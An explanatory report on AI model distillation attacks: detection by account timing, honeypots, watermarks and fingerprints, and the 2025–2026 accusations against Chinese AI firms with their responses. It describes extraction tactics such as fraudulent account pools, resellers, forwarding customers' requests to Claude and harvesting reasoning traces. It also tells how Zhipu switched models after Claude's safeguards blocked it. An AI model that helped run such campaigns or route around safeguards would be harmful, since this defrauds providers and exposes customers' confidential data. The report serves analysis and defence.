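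Anthropic says it has connected accounts using payment methods, IP addresses, request metadata and coordinated timing. Repeated wording can also help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign that inserted the same prompt into every request.

Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied timing in detail. Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next query. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and when one falls idle another soon becomes active. This regularity can be measured with

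R = (variance of the number of busy accounts) / (sum of the accounts' separate variances)

If each account is busy 20% of the time, its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the variances of 40 accounts add up to 6.4. If the accounts belong to 40 unrelated customers, the number of busy accounts also has a variance of 6.4, so R is 1. If the eight programs never pause, exactly eight accounts are always busy, so the variance of that number and R are both zero.

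The timing method started with 20% of a group's accounts and ranked the rest within 20 minutes. For several common ways of dividing queries among accounts, it ranked a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen outsider 92% to 100% of the time. The tests involved at most about 3,000 accounts. Among a million accounts, a method with a 92% rate would rank an average of 80,000 outsiders above each member, so an owner would need to narrow the search first.

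The provider can also delay the end of randomly chosen answers by a fraction of a second. If the next query on another account tends to arrive late after those answers, the same program is probably using both accounts. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate how often such a pattern would arise by chance. But the method shows only that the accounts share software, not that anyone is copying the model, since a company that spreads its own work over several accounts produces the same pattern.

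### What providers report about their defences

Providers have more data than researchers but publish little that outsiders could use to check their results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut distillers' data harvest by around 90% to 99%. The company can't count data taken by undetected distillers, so the true reduction could be smaller.

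*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers for blocking attempts to extract Claude's reasoning below 0.1%. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, 63% of customers who each sent 1,000 innocent requests would still have at least one blocked. One block is therefore poor grounds for closing an account.

OpenAI bans thousands or even tens of thousands of coordinated accounts in a week, sometimes removing whole networks at once, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. The number of bans measures how much the company enforces its rules, but outsiders can't judge how accurate the bans are without knowing how many banned customers were innocent.

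### Honeypots

An owner who doubts an alarm may prefer a response that does little harm to an innocent customer, such as a honeypot, a decoy meant to occupy attackers. In June 2026, Dai and Dong built one from true but useless information, such as obsolete medical theories. For medicine and finance, they arranged 1,500 topics in a network and kept only those that barely improved a test model's exam results.

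The system watches for long queries, words such as "define" and "explain", and sustained activity. Once a session looks suspicious, the system still answers correctly but adds a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic. A person can ignore that sentence, but a copying program that takes its next questions from unfamiliar topics in earlier answers will probably ask about the honeypot topic. Each honeypot answer then leads to three more topics.

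With 500 queries, the honeypot reduced the average agreement between GPT-4.1 and its copies from 44.0% to 37.8% of test questions. On one medical exam, the honeypot received about three quarters of the queries, but agreement fell by about eight percentage points. The student model probably agreed with the target on many questions before any copying. The honeypot had less effect on attackers that did not use earlier answers to choose their questions.

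None of 8,242 ordinary test questions set off the detector. If these questions were typical, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.04%. But the researchers tested them one at a time, whereas suspicion builds up over a session. The formula for suspicion also uses the attacker's total query budget, which a real owner would have to guess.

An owner trying to trace a model to its teacher needs a signal that would be unlikely to appear unless the model had learned from that teacher. Honeypot facts in a rival's model would prove little, since they are true and available elsewhere.

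### Watermarks that pass into a student

An owner can hide a watermark in a model's answers using the method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). A secret key and the preceding token determine how the vocabulary is divided into "green" and "red" tokens. The model slightly raises the logits of green tokens, so it chooses them more often, but readers don't notice.

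If half the vocabulary is green, unmarked text should contain about 50% green tokens. Someone with the key can count the green tokens g among n tokens and calculate

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds the expected count. For 560 green tokens out of 1,000, z is 3.8, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about once in 13,500 tests.

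A student trained on marked text may pick up a weaker form of the preference. Suppose 52% of its tokens are green. In 1,000 tokens, z is 1.3, and chance would produce a result at least that high about one time in ten. In 20,000 tokens, the same percentage gives a z of 5.7, which chance would produce or exceed less than once in 100 million times. The owner can therefore make up for a faint mark by collecting more text, as long as the tokens count as separate evidence, which repeated phrases do not.

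Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that such traces can be detected in practice. With access to a student's weights, they found strong evidence that the student had trained on watermarked text, even when that text made up only 5% of its training text. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the student had not trained on watermarked text, was below 0.00001.

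That probability is correct only if unmarked models choose green tokens half the time. A key may happen to favour common phrases, which would raise the count for every model. A tiny p-value can then be misleading, as one was in the October 2026 benchmark. An owner should therefore run the test on several unrelated models before accusing anyone.

Watermarks can also make the service worse. Dai and Dong compared their honeypot with a watermark designed to survive distillation and found that the watermark reduced accuracy for ordinary users by 4.8%, the largest loss among the defences they tested. An owner also has to add the watermark before the copying begins.

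A positive test does not show how the marked text got into a rival's training data. Customers post chatbot answers online, and the rival may have collected them from there. An owner could narrow the possibilities by using a separate key to mark the answers sent to suspicious accounts. If the rival's model carried only that key's mark, ordinary public posts would be a less likely explanation.

### Fingerprints

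A fingerprint is a set of questions whose answers distinguish a model and its copies from other models. Unusual mistakes are better evidence of copying than correct answers, which are of little use because good models share them.

Suppose an owner selects 100 questions that its model gets wrong, and unrelated models give the same wrong answer to 10 of them on average. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the number of matches is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. A rival model that gives the same wrong answer to 30 questions is almost seven standard deviations above the average.

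The comparison fails if the unrelated models are badly chosen. Two developers who start from the same public model may produce models with the same mistakes, even though neither copied the other. If other models built from that public model also match on about 30 questions, the match is not evidence of copying.

Some owners create the unusual answers deliberately. In *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues trained image classifiers to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of pictures. A model copied by stealing the weights gives the same wrong labels. A student model trained on the original's answers to other pictures may never learn them, so this method is better suited to proving weight theft than distillation.

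### Testing for particular answers

An owner can also look for signs that a rival trained on particular replies. Language models usually give higher probabilities to texts they have trained on, but also to any well-written, predictable text. The owner therefore needs similar replies that the rival could not have seen, for comparison.

An owner can generate two replies to each query, send one at random and keep the other secret. If a rival never trained on the sent replies, its model should assign a higher probability to the sent reply than to the secret one about half the time. If it does so for 560 out of 1,000 pairs, z is 3.8. This test doesn't depend on choosing suitable unrelated models for comparison, because the owner's random choice is the only systematic difference between the sent and secret replies.

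The test requires the probabilities that the rival's model assigns to whole texts. Anyone can calculate these for a model with public weights, but many commercial services no longer provide them. The owner must also have generated the spare replies when the queries arrived. As with watermarks, a positive result could occur because the rival trained on replies that customers posted online.

In *Dataset Inference* (2021), Maini, Yaghini and Papernot looked for traces of the target's training data in suspected copies of image classifiers. They reported identifying copies with more than 99% confidence while revealing only 50 training examples. The method assumes that the rival didn't independently train on the same data. That assumption is weak for language models, because their developers all collect text from the public web.

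### When a model uses a rival's name

People often suspect copying when a model's output names another company as the model's developer. In December 2023, users found that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had accidentally trained Grok on some of them.

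A model's use of a rival's name is not reliable evidence of copying. Forums, articles and public datasets contain many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, so almost any recent model could have learned to repeat the name even if its developer never queried the rival. A developer who did copy the rival can also remove the name from the training data, so its absence is not reliable evidence against copying.

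When a rival's chatbot says it is Claude, that may sometimes be true. Anthropic alleges that two rivals secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. If they did, the customer's answer may have come from Claude itself, in which case it would not show how the rival trained its own model.

### Who can check the evidence

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim, and few outsiders have what they need to check most of them.

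| Evidence | The most it can establish | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Query logs | An account's queries resemble copying | The provider, or an auditor with access to the logs |
| Payment, network and timing records | One operator probably controls several accounts | The provider, or a court that can demand the records |
| Watermark | A model trained on marked text | Anyone with the key, enough of the model's output and models for comparison |
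| Fingerprint | Two models are more alike than unrelated models | Anyone with the questions and suitable models for comparison |
| Sent and secret replies | A model trained on particular replies | Anyone with both sets, proof of the random choice and the model's probabilities |
| A model's name for itself | The model produces a rival's name | Any user |

An owner who alone holds the key could also mislead people, even unintentionally. Someone who tries 1,000 watermark keys on a model that wasn't copied should expect one to give a p-value of 0.001 or less by chance. To prevent this, the owner can deposit the key and a description of the test with a neutral party before examining any rival's model. The neutral party can then run the test and keep the key secret, since publishing it would help copiers remove the watermark.

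## What AI companies reported in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it suspected the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. By September 2026, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies, and three US government agencies had also published accusations. The accusers hold nearly all the evidence, mostly query logs and account records. They have published counts and descriptions, but not the logs or records themselves.

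### OpenAI and DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. About a week later, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. Microsoft's security researchers had noticed suspicious traffic as early as 2024, when people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek took large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

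Microsoft's observation was about data leaving OpenAI's service, while Sacks's claim was about how DeepSeek trained its model. Large downloads make Sacks's claim more plausible but don't prove it, since a company might also collect a rival's answers to compare the two companies' models. None of these statements came with a count of queries or a test of R1.

DeepSeek answered part of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages that included AI-generated text, so R1 could have picked up some of ChatGPT's answers indirectly, as Grok did.

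### Google's report on Gemini

On February 12, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. It concluded from the breadth of the questions that the operator was trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google did not name the operator, but it attributed extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world. It said that none of the state-backed hacking groups it tracks had directly attacked its models in 2025.

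Google says its systems detected the campaign in real time and protected Gemini's full reasoning traces. It claims only to have "lowered the risk" of the attack, and the operator may well have kept the ordinary answers.

*Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (Ars Technica, 2026) describes Google's publication as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero, and calls its talk of intellectual property theft somewhat loaded. The first criticism applies to every company disclosure of this kind, because the company that reports the event also defines it, counts it and judges its own response.

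### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published the most figures on model extraction. On February 23, 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, each apparently one request and Claude's answer.

In June, in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). On September 10, Anthropic gave counts for five companies, including Alibaba. It also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no counts for them.

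| Published | Accused | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Stated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Not named | – | Over 100,000 | – | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | – | Over 150,000 | – | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive answers |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot | – | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
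| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | – | Over 13 million | – | Coding and use of tools |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | – | 28 million | – | – |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | – | Reasoning |
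| Anthropic, September | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 during ten days | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Answers to its own customers' requests |

In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had collected Claude's answers to imitate and had also asked Claude to score answers against lists of criteria. A developer can use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so that the student model learns from Claude's judgement without imitating its wording. A watermark in Claude's replies would probably not pass into a model trained only on the scores. DeepSeek also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy censors, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

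Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, tried to copy cybersecurity skills from other companies' models before releasing GLM 5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. It then turned to another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Some of the exchanges in Anthropic's logs may therefore come from an attempt to copy another company's model.

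### How the counts fit together

The February and September counts do not overlap, because Anthropic published the first on February 23 and the periods in the second begin in March at the earliest. Moonshot's two counts total at least 26.4 million exchanges, excluding any between late February and May.

Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in its February post, and later 12.1 million in 14 days in July, or roughly 860,000 a day. DeepSeek may have been copying much more by then, but Anthropic also found that it was forwarding some customers' requests to Claude, and does not say how many of the 12.1 million exchanges came from forwarding. The February post does not give dates for any campaign, so readers cannot calculate an earlier daily rate.

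The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. Reuters reported on the letter on June 25, and the September count covers May to July. If the letter's 28 million exchanges all fell within that period, Anthropic later added 123 million to the total. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so the 37 days from June 25 to the end of July could account for at most 111 million of them. The rest would have taken place before June 25, which means that either the June count stopped earlier or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

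September's counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of them. The counts cover different periods, so daily averages are fairer to compare. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, DeepSeek 860,000, Moonshot 250,000, Zhipu 200,000 and Xiaomi 20,000.

Even these averages do not show how much training data each company obtained. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, but in most of them Claude was cleaning up material that Zhipu had already collected. Exchanges also vary widely in length. A request to continue a long programming session may include thousands of lines of code, while a request to score an answer may produce a single number.

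### How the operators organised their campaigns

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the accused companies generally used resellers, known in the trade as "transfer stations". According to Anthropic, these resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers.

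Alibaba mainly used two pools of accounts. The first contained nearly 5,000, and when Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. At the peak of the campaign, active accounts averaged up to about 850 requests a day each.

Moonshot spread its traffic much more thinly. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The PRADA detector missed attack accounts that each sent about that many queries.

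Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but some of the answers came from Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and trained on material from them. DeepSeek did much the same with selected customers who reached its models through certain programming tools. A company that forwards its customers' questions to Claude collects real questions along with Claude's answers, so it does not have to invent queries. It can also serve its customers with a competitor's model.

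The forwarding breached customers' confidentiality by sending their secrets to an American company without their knowledge. One person, who Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance records about an individual in Chengdu to what looked like Kimi. DeepSeek forwarded requests containing working passwords for a Russian government database.

Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and later sent them to Claude to produce training data. As far as Anthropic could tell, it did not pass Claude's answers on to those customers. Xiaomi had offered one MiMo model free for a trial period, and Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have done so to attract programmers whose sessions it could use. Most of the copying began just as the trial was ending. The timing fits this explanation, but companies also offer free trials to win customers.

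Some companies collected a model's answers without sending the questions themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries such as apps and routing services. A provider searching its logs for a copying campaign would find only the original users' ordinary requests. Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that would collect conversations with American models. It cites as evidence that the reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and not MiniMax's own or any other Chinese model. A reseller interested only in profit might make the same choice, so the hidden ownership is more suspicious than the choice of models.

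Some operators also obtained Claude's hidden reasoning traces, according to Anthropic.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their services. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. The links to individuals are stronger evidence than the timing, because several companies may be preparing similar products at once.

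Shared account networks make such identification harder. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it had to sort individual requests as well as accounts to count each company's exchanges. A sorting mistake would move requests from one company's total to another's, or add an innocent customer's requests to the totals. Anthropic states "high confidence" in its attributions but gives no margin of error for the counts.

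The contents of the requests may be stronger evidence than the accounts. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop internal systems for building models. Such requests can contain the company's own code, which could show Anthropic how the company planned to use the answers.

Anthropic has not published these requests, even in edited form. In the same September report, it accused a Chinese app studio of running a network of fake dating apps and listed the studio's web domains and an IP address for others to check. The accounts of the distillation campaigns include no comparable list. There may be good reasons for this, such as protecting customers' data and keeping detection methods secret, but outsiders must rely on Anthropic's word.

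### The US government's accusations

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Unlike Anthropic, the agencies name StepFun and omit Xiaomi and SenseTime.

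The agencies allege in the advisory that DeepSeek copied 12 American models and Moonshot copied 18. They say Alibaba wanted to improve its models' software engineering and customer service dialogue, MiniMax wanted to improve its M2 model, and StepFun wanted to improve the coding skills of its Step 4 model.

Some of these details conflict with public release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied the 12 models listed for it between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September, both after DeepSeek released R1 in January. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant newer versions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the period they give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes under a licence that allows reuse,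 so training on its answers would not ordinarily be unauthorised distillation.

The agencies and Anthropic also differ about Fable. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded the vast majority of the 300,000 customer requests to Opus, and it describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic lacked or chose not to publish.

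The two accounts are not always independent where they agree. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis for security professionals, notes that the agencies rely on industry disclosures for the size of the account networks. The agencies also repeat Anthropic's February report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

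The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this means awareness, not direction. SecureWorld adds that the agencies offer no direct evidence of state coordination.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that it understates the full cost of developing the model. But as SecureWorld observes, they provide no independent estimate, so readers cannot tell how much DeepSeek saved through distillation.

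The agencies advise companies to alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them, for example by giving shallower reasoning. The Next Web and SecureWorld object that innocent customers would unknowingly get worse answers. This could affect many people, since even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent accounts when copiers are rare.

### Replies from China and the accused companies

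The companies have said little. None of the six that the US agencies named responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in June.

The Chinese government has replied on behalf of the accused Chinese companies. In April, after the White House made similar accusations, a Foreign Ministry spokesman called them groundless and a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. In September, the Commerce Ministry said the accusations had no legal basis. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry's main arguments, that distillation is a neutral and common technique and that American companies have distilled Chinese models too. The ministry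 offered talks with the United States but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

The ministry is right about the technique, as the US agencies and Anthropic acknowledge. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because distilling a model whose licence allows it is different from using false identities to copy one whose owner forbids it. The ministry itself says China's open-source models are available to companies everywhere, including American ones. In its statement, the ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts or deny any particular figure.

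Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, raise the stronger objection that the US agencies provided no evidence. The agencies gave names, dates and lists of models, but these are also claims, and the advisory's description of each company's conduct includes no records that readers could use to check them.

Other critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, wrote in February that Anthropic had stolen training data "at massive scale" and paid multi-billion-dollar settlements. Chen and Zhang cite a Reuters report of one settlement, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of training on their books without permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* also cites lawsuits by artists, authors and media organisations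 against American AI companies. These cases weaken the companies' moral position, but they are irrelevant to whether Alibaba sent 151 million requests to Claude.

Chen and Zhang's main expert, Tian Feng, said that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime, where Tian used to run a research institute.

### What the new safeguards reduced

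In October, Anthropic described the 90% to 99% cut in data harvested after its new safeguards as a fall of more than 90% in the "rate of distillation". Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic on a narrower measure, saying that distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The 90% figure therefore does not show that companies sent 90% fewer requests or collected 90% fewer ordinary answers.

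How much this matters depends on how useful the traces are. According to 许, Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. The student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The full traces helped, but the student trained on summaries still did well. Without the students' scores before training, we can't tell how much of their ability came from Claude.

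Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) made such a comparison for a much smaller student in *CoT-Proxy*. They trained Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the visible outputs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the reasoning summaries that the API returns. The student's score rose from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, which tests everyday tasks in simulated apps.

In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues used an open Qwen model as the teacher to separate the effects of actions and summaries. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised the small student's AppWorld score from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of the reasoning raised it to 35%. Keeping full traces secret therefore makes copying less effective, though a student can still learn a good deal from the actions and summaries. Withholding summaries too would probably make copying even harder,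 but customers could no longer use them to check the model's work.

OpenAI published an account of its defences on November 20. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The test measured resistance to a fixed set of attacks that OpenAI chose, whereas Anthropic's figure concerns what real distillers obtained. Neither figure covers methods that the company reporting it has yet to discover. OpenAI also found that student models trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries, which agrees with Anthropic's result.

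O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it in order to notice when an automated system is going wrong. 许 reports that Anthropic's measures required some developers to update their software, and that since September 24 the company has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, including those blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers.

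### From traffic to better models

The accusers claim that the traffic came from a particular company, that the company used the responses in a training run, and that the training produced a more capable model. Their evidence is strongest for the traffic, because a provider can count the requests it receives. The published replies from China dispute that the traffic was an attack more than they dispute that it occurred. An auditor with access to the logs could check the request counts, the links between accounts, and at least some of the links to companies.

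The evidence that the companies trained on Claude's outputs is more mixed. According to Anthropic, Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into training data and used it for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If Anthropic saw the conversion software, it has good evidence of what Alibaba intended. It would still need information from inside Alibaba to know which examples went into the final training run. Developers usually discard some of the data they collect, and the accused companies also used Claude for grading, cleaning and programming.

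None of the accusations described here includes results from a watermark or fingerprint test on a suspected copy, although an outsider could look for traces of Claude's answers in the Qwen models. Such a test would be especially useful for models with public weights, because other researchers could examine them too.

The least certain point is how much distillation improved the accused companies' models. Anthropic says that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. In April, however, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that the copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). These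 statements could all be true, since distillation can greatly improve a model and still leave it less capable than the original. None of them includes a measured gain for any of the accused companies' models.

Anthropic supports its claim with its own experiments, in which student models improved substantially after training on fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected. Together with the results of Kopiczko and colleagues, these experiments show that the campaigns could have produced large gains, but not how large the gains were. The gain depends on the student model, and a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek starts with far more ability than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The number of exchanges does not measure the gain either. In the October 2026 benchmark, a hundred times as many queries did not improve the simplest method's accuracy.

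Alibaba also used Claude for work other than distillation, including building reinforcement-learning environments and studying new model architectures. This work could improve a Qwen model even if Alibaba never trained it on Claude's answers. Only Alibaba could separate this effect from that of distillation, by training the model again without Claude's answers.

### Commercial and political interests

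Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it has long supported restricting exports of advanced chips to China. In February, it used its findings to defend those restrictions. It argued that if Chinese companies progressed by copying, their success does not show that they can do without American chips, and that they need chips to copy on a large scale. The argument is reasonable, but it gives Anthropic a reason to attribute as much of the companies' progress as possible to copying.

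Anthropic also has incentives to play down extraction. According to 许, Anthropic itself pointed out that a company loses money by blocking distillers, because they pay for their queries. Admitting that competitors made over 151 million exchanges through fraudulent accounts is embarrassing for a company that sells security-conscious AI. By October, when Anthropic was describing its new safeguards, it had an interest in reporting a large fall in extraction.

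The US agencies published their accusations as part of a wider government policy against distillation, and China's ministries were defending national companies. Both sides' interests are good reasons to look for independent evidence. An independent auditor could check Anthropic's counts without publishing customers' messages, but would also need the accused companies' training records to find out what the copying achieved.

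## What practitioner surveys and incident databases record

The accusations of 2025 and 2026 came from a few of the largest AI companies and the US government. Many other organisations deploy models but seldom publish anything about attacks. Researchers have tried to learn about these attacks through anonymous surveys of practitioners and databases of incident reports.

### What practitioners have seen

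In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. They recruited most participants by messaging members of online communities, and did not pay them. When asked whether they had ever experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems, 24 participants (17.3%) said yes. The researchers asked these 24 to describe what had happened.

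| What the participant described | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion: inputs that make a model give wrong answers | 3 |
| Poisoning: tampering with a model's training | 2 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another attack not aimed at a model, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

No participant described model stealing. The count of five attacks on models may be too high, because two of the participants who described evasion, both writing about self-driving cars, doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

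A good deal of copying could have occurred even though none of the 139 people reported a case. If 1% of all practitioners had seen one, about a quarter of random samples of this size would include no one who had. If 3% had, fewer than one sample in 50 would. The survey therefore suggests that few practitioners had knowingly encountered model stealing, if the volunteers resembled other practitioners and none of the nine unclear replies referred to a case.

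The question's wording may also have discouraged such replies, since copying a model through ordinary queries doesn't obviously circumvent anything. Only about a third of the participants said they knew about security. As many as 35 were academics without industry experience, which the researchers say may have led them to underestimate how often attacks happen.

Few participants worried about model stealing. When the researchers asked for the most pressing security challenges, before mentioning any particular attack, model stealing came up in one reply and poisoning in seven. The researchers later described model stealing in two sentences and asked how relevant it was. Participants who thought it was relevant mostly mentioned lost intellectual property, harm to the business, or the benefit to a competitor.

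Thirteen participants considered copying irrelevant because of how people used their model. One of them argued that an outsider without expertise in the field could not interpret the model's results correctly. Seven said outsiders had no access to the model, and three said they replaced it so often that an old version had little value. Another expected the model to run on customers' devices, where an attacker would have it anyway. Some of these are good reasons not to worry, but a company that considers copying irrelevant is unlikely to look for it, so its staff would have little to report in a survey.

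### How many models outsiders can query

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about what other people could access in one of their AI projects. They looked for people who worked directly with models or data and left out those who only used products such as ChatGPT.

Outsiders could query the model in 39.5% of cases and could not in 48.1%. To copy a model by querying it, an outsider must also see the answers, and 35.3% of participants allowed both. For 4.1%, the model itself was also accessible, so outsiders did not need to copy it through queries. In roughly another 10% of cases, outsiders could see answers but could not choose the queries. A company that buys transcripts of other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, similarly sees answers to queries it did not choose.

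These shares may understate how many models a customer could copy. The researchers grouped clients with employees as insiders and used "third party" to mean anyone at all. A participant whose model was open only to paying customers could therefore have answered that outsiders had no access. The campaigns against Claude ran mostly through customer accounts.

The researchers also asked how many queries outsiders could send, and compared the answers with the numbers needed by 40 published attacks.

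| Queries | Practitioners who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. Of the 40 attacks, 25 needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of practitioners set a limit in that range. Practitioners usually allowed either very few queries or an unlimited number. The researchers recommend that future work focus on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries.

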